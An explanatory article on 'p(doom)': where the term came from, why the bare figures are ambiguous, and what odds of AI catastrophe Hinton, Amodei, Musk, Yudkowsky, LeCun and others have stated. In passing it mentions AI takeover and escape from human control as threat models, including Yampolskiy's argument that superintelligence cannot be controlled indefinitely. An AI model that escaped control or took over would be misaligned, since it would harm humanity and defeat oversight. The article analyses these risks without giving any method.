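# p(doom) in Public: How AI Leaders' Stated Odds of Catastrophe Spread and Were Used

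## What is p(doom), and where did the term come from?

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. People usually give a percentage, and their answers cover nearly the whole scale. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites one researcher's estimate of 99% and another's of effectively zero. The term started as shorthand on an internet forum in 2009. Since 2023, executives of AI companies, Turing Award winners, journalists and regulators have used it in public, often when asked "What's your p(doom)?"

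### Degrees of belief

A p(doom) is a credence, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts it with a figure from 1662, when the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Graunt's figure was a frequency that anyone with the same records could recalculate. Nobody has records of AI catastrophes, because humanity has not gone extinct before.

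AISafety.info, a team of specialists and volunteers who explain the field to newcomers, illustrates the idea with a sports match in *What is "p(doom)"?*. Suppose a spectator gives team A a 20% chance of winning. Even if the two teams have never met and there are no past results to summarise, the spectator should be willing to risk $4 to win $1 by betting that team A will lose. The spectator would expect to break even, because an 80% chance of gaining $1 balances a 20% chance of losing $4. A p(doom) of 20% expresses the same strength of belief.

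*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating a p(doom). Each speaker privately weighs how soon powerful AI will arrive, how well governments will handle it, and how hard alignment (making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend) will be. Two well-informed people can therefore give very different probabilities without either making an arithmetic mistake, and one person's number can change with whatever they are thinking about that week.

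Credences must still obey the rules of probability. Someone who puts human extinction at 20% cannot consistently put existential catastrophe, which includes extinction, at 10%. So although there is no data to test a stated number against, a listener can sometimes check whether it fits the speaker's other beliefs.

Giving a number is clearer than describing the risk in words. "I'm optimistic" may mean a p(doom) below 1% to one person and below 20% to another, as AISafety.info notes, so two people can use the same word without noticing that they disagree. The word "doom" is also misleading because it suggests that the outcome is fated. A p(doom) is the probability that a catastrophe happens, and someone who gives a high one may still think that people could prevent it.

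### What a bare percentage leaves out

A probability must refer to a defined event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on the ways AI could end civilisation, recommends that anyone who states such a probability define the event, the setting in which the AI operates, the period of time, and the evidence and assumptions. People seldom specify any of this when they state a p(doom) aloud, so a listener has to ask which outcome they mean, by when, on what condition, and whether the figure already accounts for other people's opinions.

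People can mean different outcomes by "doom." *Disambiguating Doom*, a post on the forum LessWrong that was up by April 2010, separated five meanings: billions of deaths, human extinction, the loss of much of the future's moral value, a small total number of observers ever living, and a failure to spread to the stars. Some of these could happen without others. A nuclear war might kill billions but leave a humanity that recovers, while an everlasting dystopia would destroy most of the future's value without human extinction.

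People still use the term in different ways. Growiec and Prettner write in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that it typically refers to human extinction within the 21st century. The campaign group PauseAI, in its *List of p(doom) values*, also includes an AI-made biological weapon that kills a large part of the population, or a cyberattack that causes social collapse. Helen Choi, who teaches engineering students at the University of Southern California, set an assignment, *What's your p(doom)?* (2025), in which "doom" could be social, environmental, political or economic collapse. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a single list of experts' estimates in two ways. The main text presents them as odds of extinction from losing control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks, but the footnote to that sentence uses the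 broader phrase "existentially catastrophic outcomes".

The choice can move one person's number a long way. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, put about 50% on humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% on extinction. Some notation from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* helps to show why. Let C be a sudden civilisation-scale catastrophe and E an existential outcome. Some catastrophes are survivable, and humanity could also lose its say over the future through slow institutional change, with no catastrophe at all. So the total existential risk has two branches:

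P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone sees a 30% chance of a catastrophe, thinks 40% of such catastrophes would be final, and sees an 8% chance of slow loss of control. The chance of a final catastrophe is then 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%, and adding slow loss of control brings the total to 20%. Asked for their p(doom), this person could honestly answer 30%, 12% or 20%, depending on which event they took "doom" to mean.

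The time horizon, the period that a probability covers, can matter even more. King's 2024 post *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists among the term's possible meanings the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years and the chance that it does so within 80 to 200. If the risk were the same every year, a 20% chance over a century would come to about 2% per decade, while a 20% chance per decade would come to about 89% over a century. Probably nobody thinks the risk is that even, but the calculation illustrates how much a figure's meaning depends on the period it covers. Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI specifies both the event and the period, giving a chance above 10% that AI systems seeking power bring about an existential catastrophe before 2070.

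*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) partly tested the effect of wording. It asked AI researchers for the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each participant saw one of three versions, which asked about future AI advances in general, human inability to control AI, or the next 100 years. The mean answer was 16.2% for the general version and 14.4% for the 100-year version, and the median was 5% for both. Because the gap in means is small and different people answered each version, it is weak evidence about how respondents treat the time horizon. The share who gave more than 10% varied more, from 41.2% to 51.4% depending on the wording.

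Then there are conditional estimates, which assume that something else happens first. Growiec and Prettner write p(doom|TAI) for the probability of extinction following the arrival of transformative AI, by which they mean AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The vertical bar reads as "given". If transformative AI were the only route to doom, the two quantities would differ by one factor:

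p(doom) = p(TAI) × p(doom|TAI)

Someone who thinks transformative AI has a 25% chance of arriving, and an 80% chance of killing everyone if it does, can give their p(doom) as 80% or 20%, depending on whether they assume it arrives. The computer scientist Geoffrey Irving's 50% estimate in October 2026 assumed that somebody creates superintelligence. Without that condition, the figure sounds like an unconditional forecast.

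The wording of a question can also add conditions to an estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard. The organisers adapted the general version of the AI researchers' question and added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. The organisers list the added word as a possible reason, along with the audience's self-selection and the more than two years of AI progress between the surveys, so nobody can tell how much "unimpeded" affected the answers.

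The remaining gap concerns whose judgement the number reflects. An independent impression is what someone believes from their own reasoning, before adjusting for what others think. An all-things-considered view is what they believe after that adjustment. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Independent impression*, the idea goes back to Rolf Nelson, a reader who complained on the blog Overcoming Bias, before LessWrong existed, that there was no accepted term for an opinion held before factoring in everyone else's.

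Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and Nobel laureate, gave the standard example in 2024, when he put the odds at more than 50% on his own reasoning and 10 to 20% after allowing for the views of others. A less eminent contributor to the same forum made a similar adjustment after assigning probabilities to eleven claims about AI and arriving at an "inside view" of around 37.5%. The contributor thought this was far too high, lowered it, and titled the post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*. Someone asked for their p(doom) in conversation might give either the initial or the adjusted number.

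### Yoshua Bengio's 20%

In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, gave ABC News in Australia his p(doom) as "around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". ABC reported that the figure rested on several inputs and printed two of them. He saw a 50% probability that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a better-than-even chance that AI itself, or humans using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale.

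Multiplying these, with the better than even chance set at its minimum, gives:

0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25

Since Bengio's second input was above 50%, the product is above 25%. The stated answer was about 20%.

This may not be a mistake, since "around, like, 20" is an informal estimate and a gap of five points may just be rounding. But if the figures are to fit together, at least one further input has to lower the result. The obvious candidate is the chance that an attack succeeds, because a system that somebody turns against humanity might still fail to cause a catastrophe. That chance would have to be 80% if the second input is 50%, about 67% if it is 60%, and 50% if it is 80%. The two published inputs are therefore compatible with very different opinions about whether humanity could defend itself, and the report gives no way to choose among them.

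The time horizon is also unclear. The ten-year period applies to the arrival of human-level AI, but the 20% may also cover AI that arrives later. If it does, there is more risk to count, and the missing factor has to be even smaller. "Catastrophic" may or may not mean extinction. The 20% is also unconditional, because it already includes an even chance that human-level AI does not arrive within ten years. If all of the risk came from AI that does arrive in that time, the conditional estimate would be 0.20 ÷ 0.50, or 40%. A newspaper could print 40% with equal justification, and it would look as though Bengio had become twice as worried.

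A fuller list of inputs would help but would not remove the problem. Carlsmith, who broke the risk into a series of premises and multiplied their probabilities, warned that the result may depend on the number of premises, because people avoid near-certainty about any single one and a longer list therefore tends to give a smaller product. Multiplying also counts only the routes that pass through every step, so Carlsmith treated the result as a lower bound. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, says that such breakdowns may tend to give lower estimates because the method is biased or because of something about the topic itself. Sempere is not convinced by the proponents' reply that there are many separate routes to doom. Bengio's inputs show the effect of extra steps on a small scale, since two steps give more than 25% and whatever else went into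 the estimate lowered it to 20%.

### From a forum comment to a "score"

The earliest known use of the term is in a comment that Tim Tyler, a programmer, left on LessWrong on 25 May 2009. LessWrong, then a few months old, was the main meeting place of the rationalist community, a loose group of people who try to reason better, often by putting probabilities on their beliefs. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned about AI, had posted an essay in which he imagined many parallel Earths and wondered whether ours was among the failing ones. Tyler thought things were going rather well, and asked why p(doom) had "apparently been so consistently overestimated".

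Tyler suggested that people who foresee the end of the world often have plans to save it, and that predictions of doom attract attention. He cited the astronomer Martin Rees, who had gained attention by mentioning a probability of 0.5 in the book *Our Final Century*, and noted that the Doomsday Clock had stood at about five minutes to midnight for over fifty years. Tyler used "doom" to mean the end of the world from any cause, not from AI in particular, and the term first appeared in his complaint that other people's estimates were too high.

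On the forums, p(doom) became a convenient shorthand and something of an inside joke. By 2011, a LessWrong user was asking Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, about AI risk and getting a range of probabilities in reply. Regulars could also ask each other for details missing from their estimates. In one exchange, a commenter checked whether another user's unconditional estimate had gone from about 5% to about 9%, and remarked that people might have to stop citing that user as an "optimist".

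Yudkowsky did not coin the term "p(doom)", though at least one LessWrong writer long assumed he had. That writer's post, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, reproduces a thread in which Yudkowsky complains that he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up AI timelines at parties, and they then invented p(doom) to trade instead.

The wider public heard the question of how likely AI is to wipe out humanity before it heard the term p(doom). OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, in March 2023. Later that month, CBS published an interview with Hinton, who still worked at Google. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* (2023) shows the interviewer asking for the chances of AI "just wiping out humanity" and whether they could put a number on it. Hinton laughed, offered somewhere between naught and 100 percent, and settled on "not inconceivable". At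 the start of May, news broke that Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the risks.

The best-known warning of that spring also came in May, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from A.I." as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, date or condition for extinction, so signatories could endorse it while disagreeing about the odds by a factor of ten or more.

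Explanations of p(doom) for outsiders followed within weeks. On 7 July, in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb*, an essay republished by *Fortune*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2023) wrote that executives and safety researchers had been offering predictions, "dubbed 'P(doom)'", about the chance of a large-scale catastrophe, but argued that such fears were overblown. The Australian ABC News article with Bengio's figure came a week later, under a headline that described p(doom) as something that had started as "a dark in-joke" and might also be one of the most important questions facing humanity. Both pieces presented the number as somebody's guess about the future.

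In December 2023, press coverage began to present p(doom) as a metric, though nobody had measured it. On the 6th, Kevin Roose introduced the term, by then fourteen years old, in the *New York Times* under the headline "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric". The next day, Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric. Here's how to calculate your score* (2023) went further, describing a scale from zero to 100 on which people in technology place themselves, but conceded that the true probability is unknown and that the definition of "doom" complicates matters.

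Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) treated the term as new slang, alongside "rizz", and explained it as a score out of 100. It called someone with a score of 80 a "doomer", a label for people who think AI catastrophe is likely, and extended the label to people who think AI is developing too fast and recklessly. The writer gave a personal p(doom) of "maybe 0.05". Readers could not tell whether this was a score out of 100, meaning 0.05% (1 in 2,000), or an ordinary probability, meaning 5% (1 in 20), which was the article's example of a low score.

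Axios was still introducing the term to readers in September 2026. Its article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put "p(doom)" in quotation marks and called it an esoteric debate that millions of people had discovered that week.

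## What numbers have AI leaders and researchers given?

Public p(doom) figures range from venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's 0% to computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.999999%. Newspapers most often repeat figures from a much narrower range. In September 2026, to show how long influential people had worried about AI, Axios cited 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, "as high as 20%" from Elon Musk and 25% from Dario Amodei. The three men were answering different questions about different outcomes, over periods that were sometimes five to ten years, sometimes thirty, and often unstated, so their figures are less of a consensus than they appear when printed together.

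### Dario Amodei

Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 to co-found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and is its chief executive. On 10 July 2023 he spoke at a *Fortune* conference in Utah, where the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked about existential risk. Oreskovic (2023) reported in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* that Amodei answered by sorting the dangers of AI by how soon they might arrive. He said bias and misinformation were already here. In a couple of years, models better at biology and engineering might help people do serious harm. Later still, AI systems that act in the world might become hard to stop, and existential risk was the extreme end of that danger. Amodei gave no number and advised the audience not to "freak out" about existential risk.

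Amodei gave the number when Kahn asked whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist. He guessed that things would go really well, but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". He was describing his general outlook, so "go wrong" might cover any of the dangers he had just listed, including ones that humanity would survive. He gave no date.

On a podcast later that year, Amodei put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes this estimate as evidence that company leaders take the danger seriously. The range covered a model going wrong by itself, people or countries misusing one, and AI setting off conflicts between them. It included catastrophes that humanity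 could survive. If humanity could not survive half of them (an invented share), Amodei's range would imply a 5–12.5% chance of a catastrophe that humanity could not survive.

Amodei gave the best-known version of his estimate on 17 September 2025, when Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, interviewed him on stage in Washington and asked for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he replied, "I really hate that term," then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

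Amodei's two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mediocre future. He may think middling outcomes are very unlikely, or he may have used "really, really badly" as shorthand for everything short of a great success, in which case the 25% includes futures that few people would call doom. The wording of the question doesn't settle which he meant. Axios explained p(doom) to its readers as the probability that AI destroys humanity. According to a post from the event, which Windows Central reproduced, VandeHei asked for the probability that AI "ends in disaster", but Amodei adopted neither phrase.

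It is hard to say whether Amodei had become more worried by 2025, when he gave only the top of his 2023 range. He may have ruled out the lower values, or he may have been keeping the answer short for a live audience. Scribner (2026) still gave his estimate as 10–25% in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton has given more versions of his estimate than anyone else in this record. The table leaves out his March 2023 answer, in which he would go no further than "not inconceivable."

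| Date | Setting | Figure | Outcome | Time horizon, where he gave one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Question session with METR | More than 50% on his own reasoning; 10–20% allowing for other people's views | "The existential threat" | |
| December 2024 | BBC radio | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| April 2025 | CBS | 10–20% | AI takes over | |
| June 2025 | Steven Bartlett's podcast | 10–20% | AI wipes us out | |
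| July 2025 | Public interview | 20% | Catastrophic harm | 20 years |
| August 2026 | CNN | 10–20% | P(doom), undefined | |
| September 2026 | BBC *Newsnight* | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills everyone | 10 years |

In the table, Hinton separated his independent impression from his all-things-considered view only in the 2024 session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. His figure fell by more than half when he took other people's opinions into account.

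Hinton's adjustment is a large concession to other people's views. He didn't explain how he made it, but a simple weighted average gives an idea of its size. Suppose his own view is exactly 50% and everyone else's is 5%, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers that Grace and colleagues published in 2024. Hinton would have to give his own view a weight of one ninth to arrive at 10%, or one third to arrive at 20%. The weights would be smaller if his own view were well above 50%, or if the people he knows were more worried than the median researcher.

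In later interviews, Hinton kept giving figures of about 10–20%, but for different outcomes. Fortune reported that he told CBS in April 2025 that AI had a 10–20% chance of taking over, and that he called this a "wild guess". An AI could take over without killing everyone, so a takeover should be at least as likely as one that ends in extinction. Two months later, he gave the same range for the chance that "they'll wipe us out", according to The Singju Post's transcript of his conversation with the podcaster Steven Bartlett. In July, Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* recorded him giving a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. Catastrophic harm includes outcomes less severe than extinction, yet his figure was still within the usual range.

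Hinton has openly said that these figures are rough. In the July interview he called them "all just gut feelings". In August 2026, on CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2026), which billed his appearance as a new warning, he said that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Scribner printed the remark directly beneath Hinton's 10–20% estimate.

Hinton seems to have changed his mind about timing. Victoria Derbyshire interviewed him on *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher had put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported his answer. Hinton thought 10% was a reasonable estimate, insisted that nobody knew how to make a good one, and said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. He had once thought the danger was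 30 to 50 years away, and later 10 to 20, but now thought it might be ten years or less.

Hinton's "10–20%" in 2024 covered thirty years and his "10%" in 2026 covered one decade, so the lower number does not show that he had become less worried. If the risk were spread evenly, 10–20% over thirty years would be between 3.5% and 7.2% per decade, which is below 10%. Hinton probably never thought the risk was even, since he expects the danger to come once AI is more intelligent than people. His total could therefore have stayed at 10–20% while he came to expect the danger sooner. On *Newsnight*, he was also judging somebody else's figure, and agreeing that a number is reasonable is a weaker claim than offering it as one's own.

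The press mostly repeats the 10–20% figure, usually as a probability of extinction. Axios did so in September 2026, giving no time horizon and omitting the estimate of more than 50%. In March 2026, Fortune described the figure as the chance of AI wiping out humans after somebody develops superintelligence, which makes it a conditional estimate. In June 2026, Fortune gave the same 10–20% as the chance of extinction within 30 years, without that condition. The two descriptions agree only if superintelligence is nearly certain to arrive soon enough for its effects to fall within the 30 years.

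Other outlets have repeated the ten-year version since *Newsnight*. The next day, The News International asked in the headline of *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026) whether AI could really kill humans within a decade. In mid-October, a Croatian newspaper article by Benčić (2026), *Čuveni nobelovac* ("The famous Nobel laureate"), still reported Hinton's verdict that 10% was not unreasonable.

### Elon Musk

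Musk co-founded OpenAI and later founded a competitor, xAI. At a conference in March 2024, he said there was some chance that AI would end humanity, and that he probably agreed with Hinton that it was about 10% or 20%. He thought the likely benefits outweighed the danger. On Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025, he said there was "only a 20% chance of annihilation". The following month, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how real the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity was. Musk put the chance of this happening within five to ten years at 20%, then "maybe 10%".

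Musk's number halved within one answer. The short horizon matters more than the halving, because he had given no period in 2024, and a 20% chance of annihilation by 2035 is a much stronger claim than a 20% chance at some point in the future. Musk tends to give these figures in passing, so a change from one to the next is not good evidence that he had reconsidered the odds. In July 2025, after xAI released its Grok 4 model, he gave no number. He thought AI would most likely be good, and had "somewhat reconciled" himself to wanting to be alive to see it even if it wasn't.

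A 30% figure attributed to Musk has also circulated. Axios gave 20% as the upper end of his estimate in September 2025 and again a year later.

Musk and Hinton have also cited each other. Musk deferred to Hinton in his 2024 answer, and Hinton said he agreed with Musk when he gave CBS his 10–20% estimate in April 2025. Hinton was already trying to allow for other people's opinions when he chose that range. Treating the two men's estimates of 10–20% as independent therefore counts some of the same opinions twice.

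### Near-certainty and near-zero

Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety at the University of Louisville, has given several figures that all round to 100%. Scribner quotes 99.99%. His other figures range from 99.9%, for extinction within a hundred years, to 99.999999%, which he gave in 2024 in response to an estimate from Musk that he considered too low. The implied chances of survival range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 million.

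Yampolskiy argues that nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely. The safeguards would have to work every time, against a system that keeps improving, and a single failure could leave no chance to recover. Any steady risk adds up to near-certainty over a long enough period, so the time horizon has a large effect on his number. Spread evenly, 99.9% over a century is about 50% per decade. Hinton's 10% per decade, continued for a century, would come to 65%. The two still disagree widely, but by much less than "99.9%" and "10%" suggest. Yampolskiy also thinks people can avoid the danger by not building superintelligence, so his figure applies only if they build it.

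Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, appears in lists of p(doom) values at more than 95%, usually without a date. He dislikes giving such numbers, and the clearest statement of his position contains no percentage. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". The prediction is conditional on someone building it that way. Scher and colleagues, who work at Yudkowsky's institute, propose an international agreement to prevent this by limiting the computing power used to train AI and enforcing the limits with inspections. They concede that governments are not close to signing such an agreement.

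For someone who holds this view, p(doom) depends heavily on politics. If governments had a 30% chance of permanently preventing superintelligence, a 95% p(doom) conditional on its being built would become an overall p(doom) of about 67% (0.70 × 0.95). A listener who hears "more than 95%" can't tell whether Yudkowsky has allowed for the chance of a ban.

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. That year he wrote that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reproduces his words. Going from 20% to 80% is a bigger change than it may look, because the odds in favour of doom go from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1. By the ordinary rules of probability, Hendrycks would have needed evidence that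 was 16 times as likely in a world heading for doom as in a world that was not. The two years ran from before ChatGPT to around the time of GPT-4, so he had plenty of new evidence, but in his short statement he doesn't explain which part of it convinced him, define doom or give a date.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now the founder of AMI Labs, is at the low end. Lists give his estimate as below 0.01%, with the explanation that AI is "less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". By September 2026, when Scribner quoted him, LeCun was calling any guess wild and describing doom as "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

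The two comparisons set very different upper limits. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000,000 from asteroids and comets, and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. By those estimates, a risk of 1 in 10,000 would be a tenth of the risk from nuclear war but a hundred times the risk from asteroids and comets. LeCun may not have changed his mind, since a small enough probability satisfies both comparisons, but his later remark is a much weaker claim.

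Andreessen's 0% reached lists of p(doom) estimates through a *New Yorker* article in March 2024. He had given his reasons in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people build and control, and that because it isn't alive, it has no wants and no motive to kill anyone. If he is right, the question rests on a false assumption, and answering zero is a way of rejecting the question.

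In the same essay, Andreessen accepts that bad people will do bad things with AI, so his zero covers a machine that turns against humanity but not human misuse, which Amodei's 10–25% explicitly included. Someone could believe Andreessen's whole argument about motives and still worry about an engineered virus. Taken literally, zero is also an unusual probability to give, because no evidence can change it. Updating a belief means multiplying its odds by the strength of the new evidence, and zero times anything is zero. Andreessen may only have meant that the risk is too small to bother with.

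### The additions of autumn 2026

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute, posted on X on 15 October 2026 that his p(doom) was 50% if somebody creates superintelligence. The figure reflected his personal uncertainty. It is one of the easiest in this section to interpret because he stated the condition. He may find the arguments on each side about equally strong, and the figure doesn't mean that he expects a catastrophe.

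Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave 5–50% in a video interview that appeared in late October. The range was wide because the answer was 5% or 50% "depending on the definition of doom". Aaronson was counting all kinds of scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role. That would include a nuclear war that began with a mistake by an AI system, even if the system had no aims of its own and did what its operators had set it up to do.

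In March 2023, Aaronson wrote on his blog that he saw around a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. If his 5% figure from 2026 refers to strict extinction, his estimate has at least doubled. But some of the increase may come from the wording, because "a causal role", the 2026 phrase, is a looser test than "a central causal role".

### How the numbers have drifted

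Amodei, Hinton and Musk gave roughly the same percentages between 2023 and 2026, even though AI improved enormously. They may have kept following the evidence and found that the good and bad news cancelled out. Anyone who expects to raise their estimate later should raise it now, so a careful forecaster should not expect new evidence to make them more worried on average.

Hinton's consistency is hard to credit because he kept the same range while so much else in his answers changed. He went from saying the danger was 30 to 50 years away to saying it might be ten years away or less, and the outcome he described changed from takeover to extinction to catastrophic harm. If he had worked out each answer afresh, the number should have moved at least a little. He told Bartlett, "I often say 10 to 20%", which sounds like a habit. He seems to use the range to convey that the risk is serious and that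 nobody knows its size. It can do that for almost any question about AI going wrong.

Hendrycks and Aaronson both raised their estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, raised his slightly, from 70% in 2023 to 70–80% in April 2025. Three people are too few to establish a trend, and Aaronson changed his definition as well as his estimate.

### Different questions and different beliefs

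Some shorter entries show how much the questions vary.

| Speaker | Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | May 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within about a year of human-level AI |
| Holden Karnofsky, former head of the funder Open Philanthropy | August 2022 | 10–90% | AI takeover, if transformative AI arrives very soon |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
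| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2023 | 70% | "AI doom", with no definition or date |
| Emad Mostaque, co-founder of Stability AI | December 2024 | 50% | AI wipes us all out, over an "undefined time period" |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |

Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of a takeover below 10% or above 90%, so his range covers the opinions he considers reasonable and isn't really an estimate. Legg and Aaronson gave the same range for different reasons. Aaronson's answer depended on the meaning of doom, while Legg had a fairly exact event in mind and thought nobody had a good estimate of its probability.

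Differences in the question can account for much of the spread. Aaronson's answer goes from 5% to 50% depending on the definition, and Paul Christiano's more than doubles. Hinton's also more than doubles when he leaves out other people's opinions. Irving's 50% is conditional on superintelligence, so multiplying it by the chance of superintelligence could give almost any lower figure. A lower bar for harm can also produce a high figure over a short period. A chart in Scribner's article, with data from researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, shows experts giving a 21% likelihood of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks and weapons between 2025 and 2030. That is close to Musk's figure for annihilation, but it describes a far less extreme event. Two people with identical beliefs could easily give answers of 5% and 50%, so a gap of that size is poor evidence that two speakers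 disagree.

The gap between LeCun and Yudkowsky is too wide for this explanation. If they agreed about the risk, and Yudkowsky's 95% was conditional on superintelligence being built while LeCun's 0.01% was unconditional, the chance of anyone ever building it would have to be about 1 in 9,500. LeCun doesn't think the chance is that low, since he expects machines to surpass people eventually. His confidence that catastrophe is unlikely comes from what he thinks their designers will be able to do.

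Hinton, who once supervised LeCun as a postdoctoral researcher, told Bartlett that LeCun thinks people will always be in control because they will build AI to be obedient, while Yudkowsky is sure that it will wipe everyone out. He considered both positions extreme. When Bartlett asked which of the two he would bet on, Hinton said the probability was somewhere in between. He said he didn't know where, but gave his usual estimate of 10 to 20%.

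## Why do interviewers ask for a p(doom)?

Interviewers ask for a p(doom) because the question is short, a guest can answer it in seconds, and the answer is easy to turn into a clip or a title. The question also makes the subject harder to avoid. By early 2024, people were starting conversations with it at Bay Area dinner parties for people worried about AI. The *Atlantic* article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) described the habit as "almost common inside, and even outside, Silicon Valley". Dario Amodei gave his 10–25% on a podcast, and Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, gave her number on the *New York Times* podcast Hard Fork.

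Podcast listeners who hear a guest say "20%" can't ask what the number covers, as they could in conversation, so they depend on the interviewer to ask.

### How three podcasts ask

Lex Fridman, a computer scientist with a popular podcast, interviewed Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in June 2025. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Fridman called p(doom) a "ridiculous concept", defined it as the probability that advanced AI might destroy all of human civilization, gave his own as about 10%, and asked for Pichai's. He didn't specify a time horizon, but many interviewers don't define the event at all.

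A host who gives a number first makes it less awkward for the guest to give one, but the guest may then stay close to the host's figure, an effect psychologists call anchoring. That can't be checked here because Pichai didn't give a number, which left Fridman's as the only percentage in the exchange. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista printed it in its report on the interview, *El CEO de Google confesó que la IA destruirá la civilización*, and Fridman himself now appears in lists of p(doom) values.

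On Lenny's Podcast, a show about building technology products, the host never used the term. In July 2025 he asked Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, for the odds that "we align AI correctly", and said he hoped the answer would make him feel better. The transcript, *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), has Mann beginning with a warning about very wide error bars. He described three possible worlds, in which alignment is nearly impossible, easy, or hard enough that people's efforts decide the outcome, and thought the last was the most likely. He added that people who haven't studied forecasting are bad at judging anything less likely than 10%, and that there are very few similar technologies to compare AI with. Only then did he put the chance of "an X-risk or extremely bad outcome" at 0–10%. (An X-risk is an existential risk.)

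The host asked about success and Mann answered about disaster, so subtracting his figure from 100% doesn't give the odds that alignment works. A misaligned system might do damage that humanity survives, and a person could cause a catastrophe with a system that follows instructions. Mann also called 0–10% his "best granularity", which suggests that he couldn't distinguish between probabilities within that range, so averaging it to 5% adds precision he had disclaimed.

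The teaser that opens the episode leaves out most of this, including the warnings about forecasting. An editor joined Mann's 0–10% to a remark from an earlier answer, that it will be too late to align the models once superintelligence exists, and cut the "probably" from that remark. The figure now comes seconds after the question about aligning AI correctly, so a distracted listener could think that Mann gives *success* at most a 10% chance. The episode's title, *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, includes Amodei's unemployment forecast, which the host had put to Mann, but leaves out Mann's own estimate, perhaps because 0–10% wasn't alarming enough.

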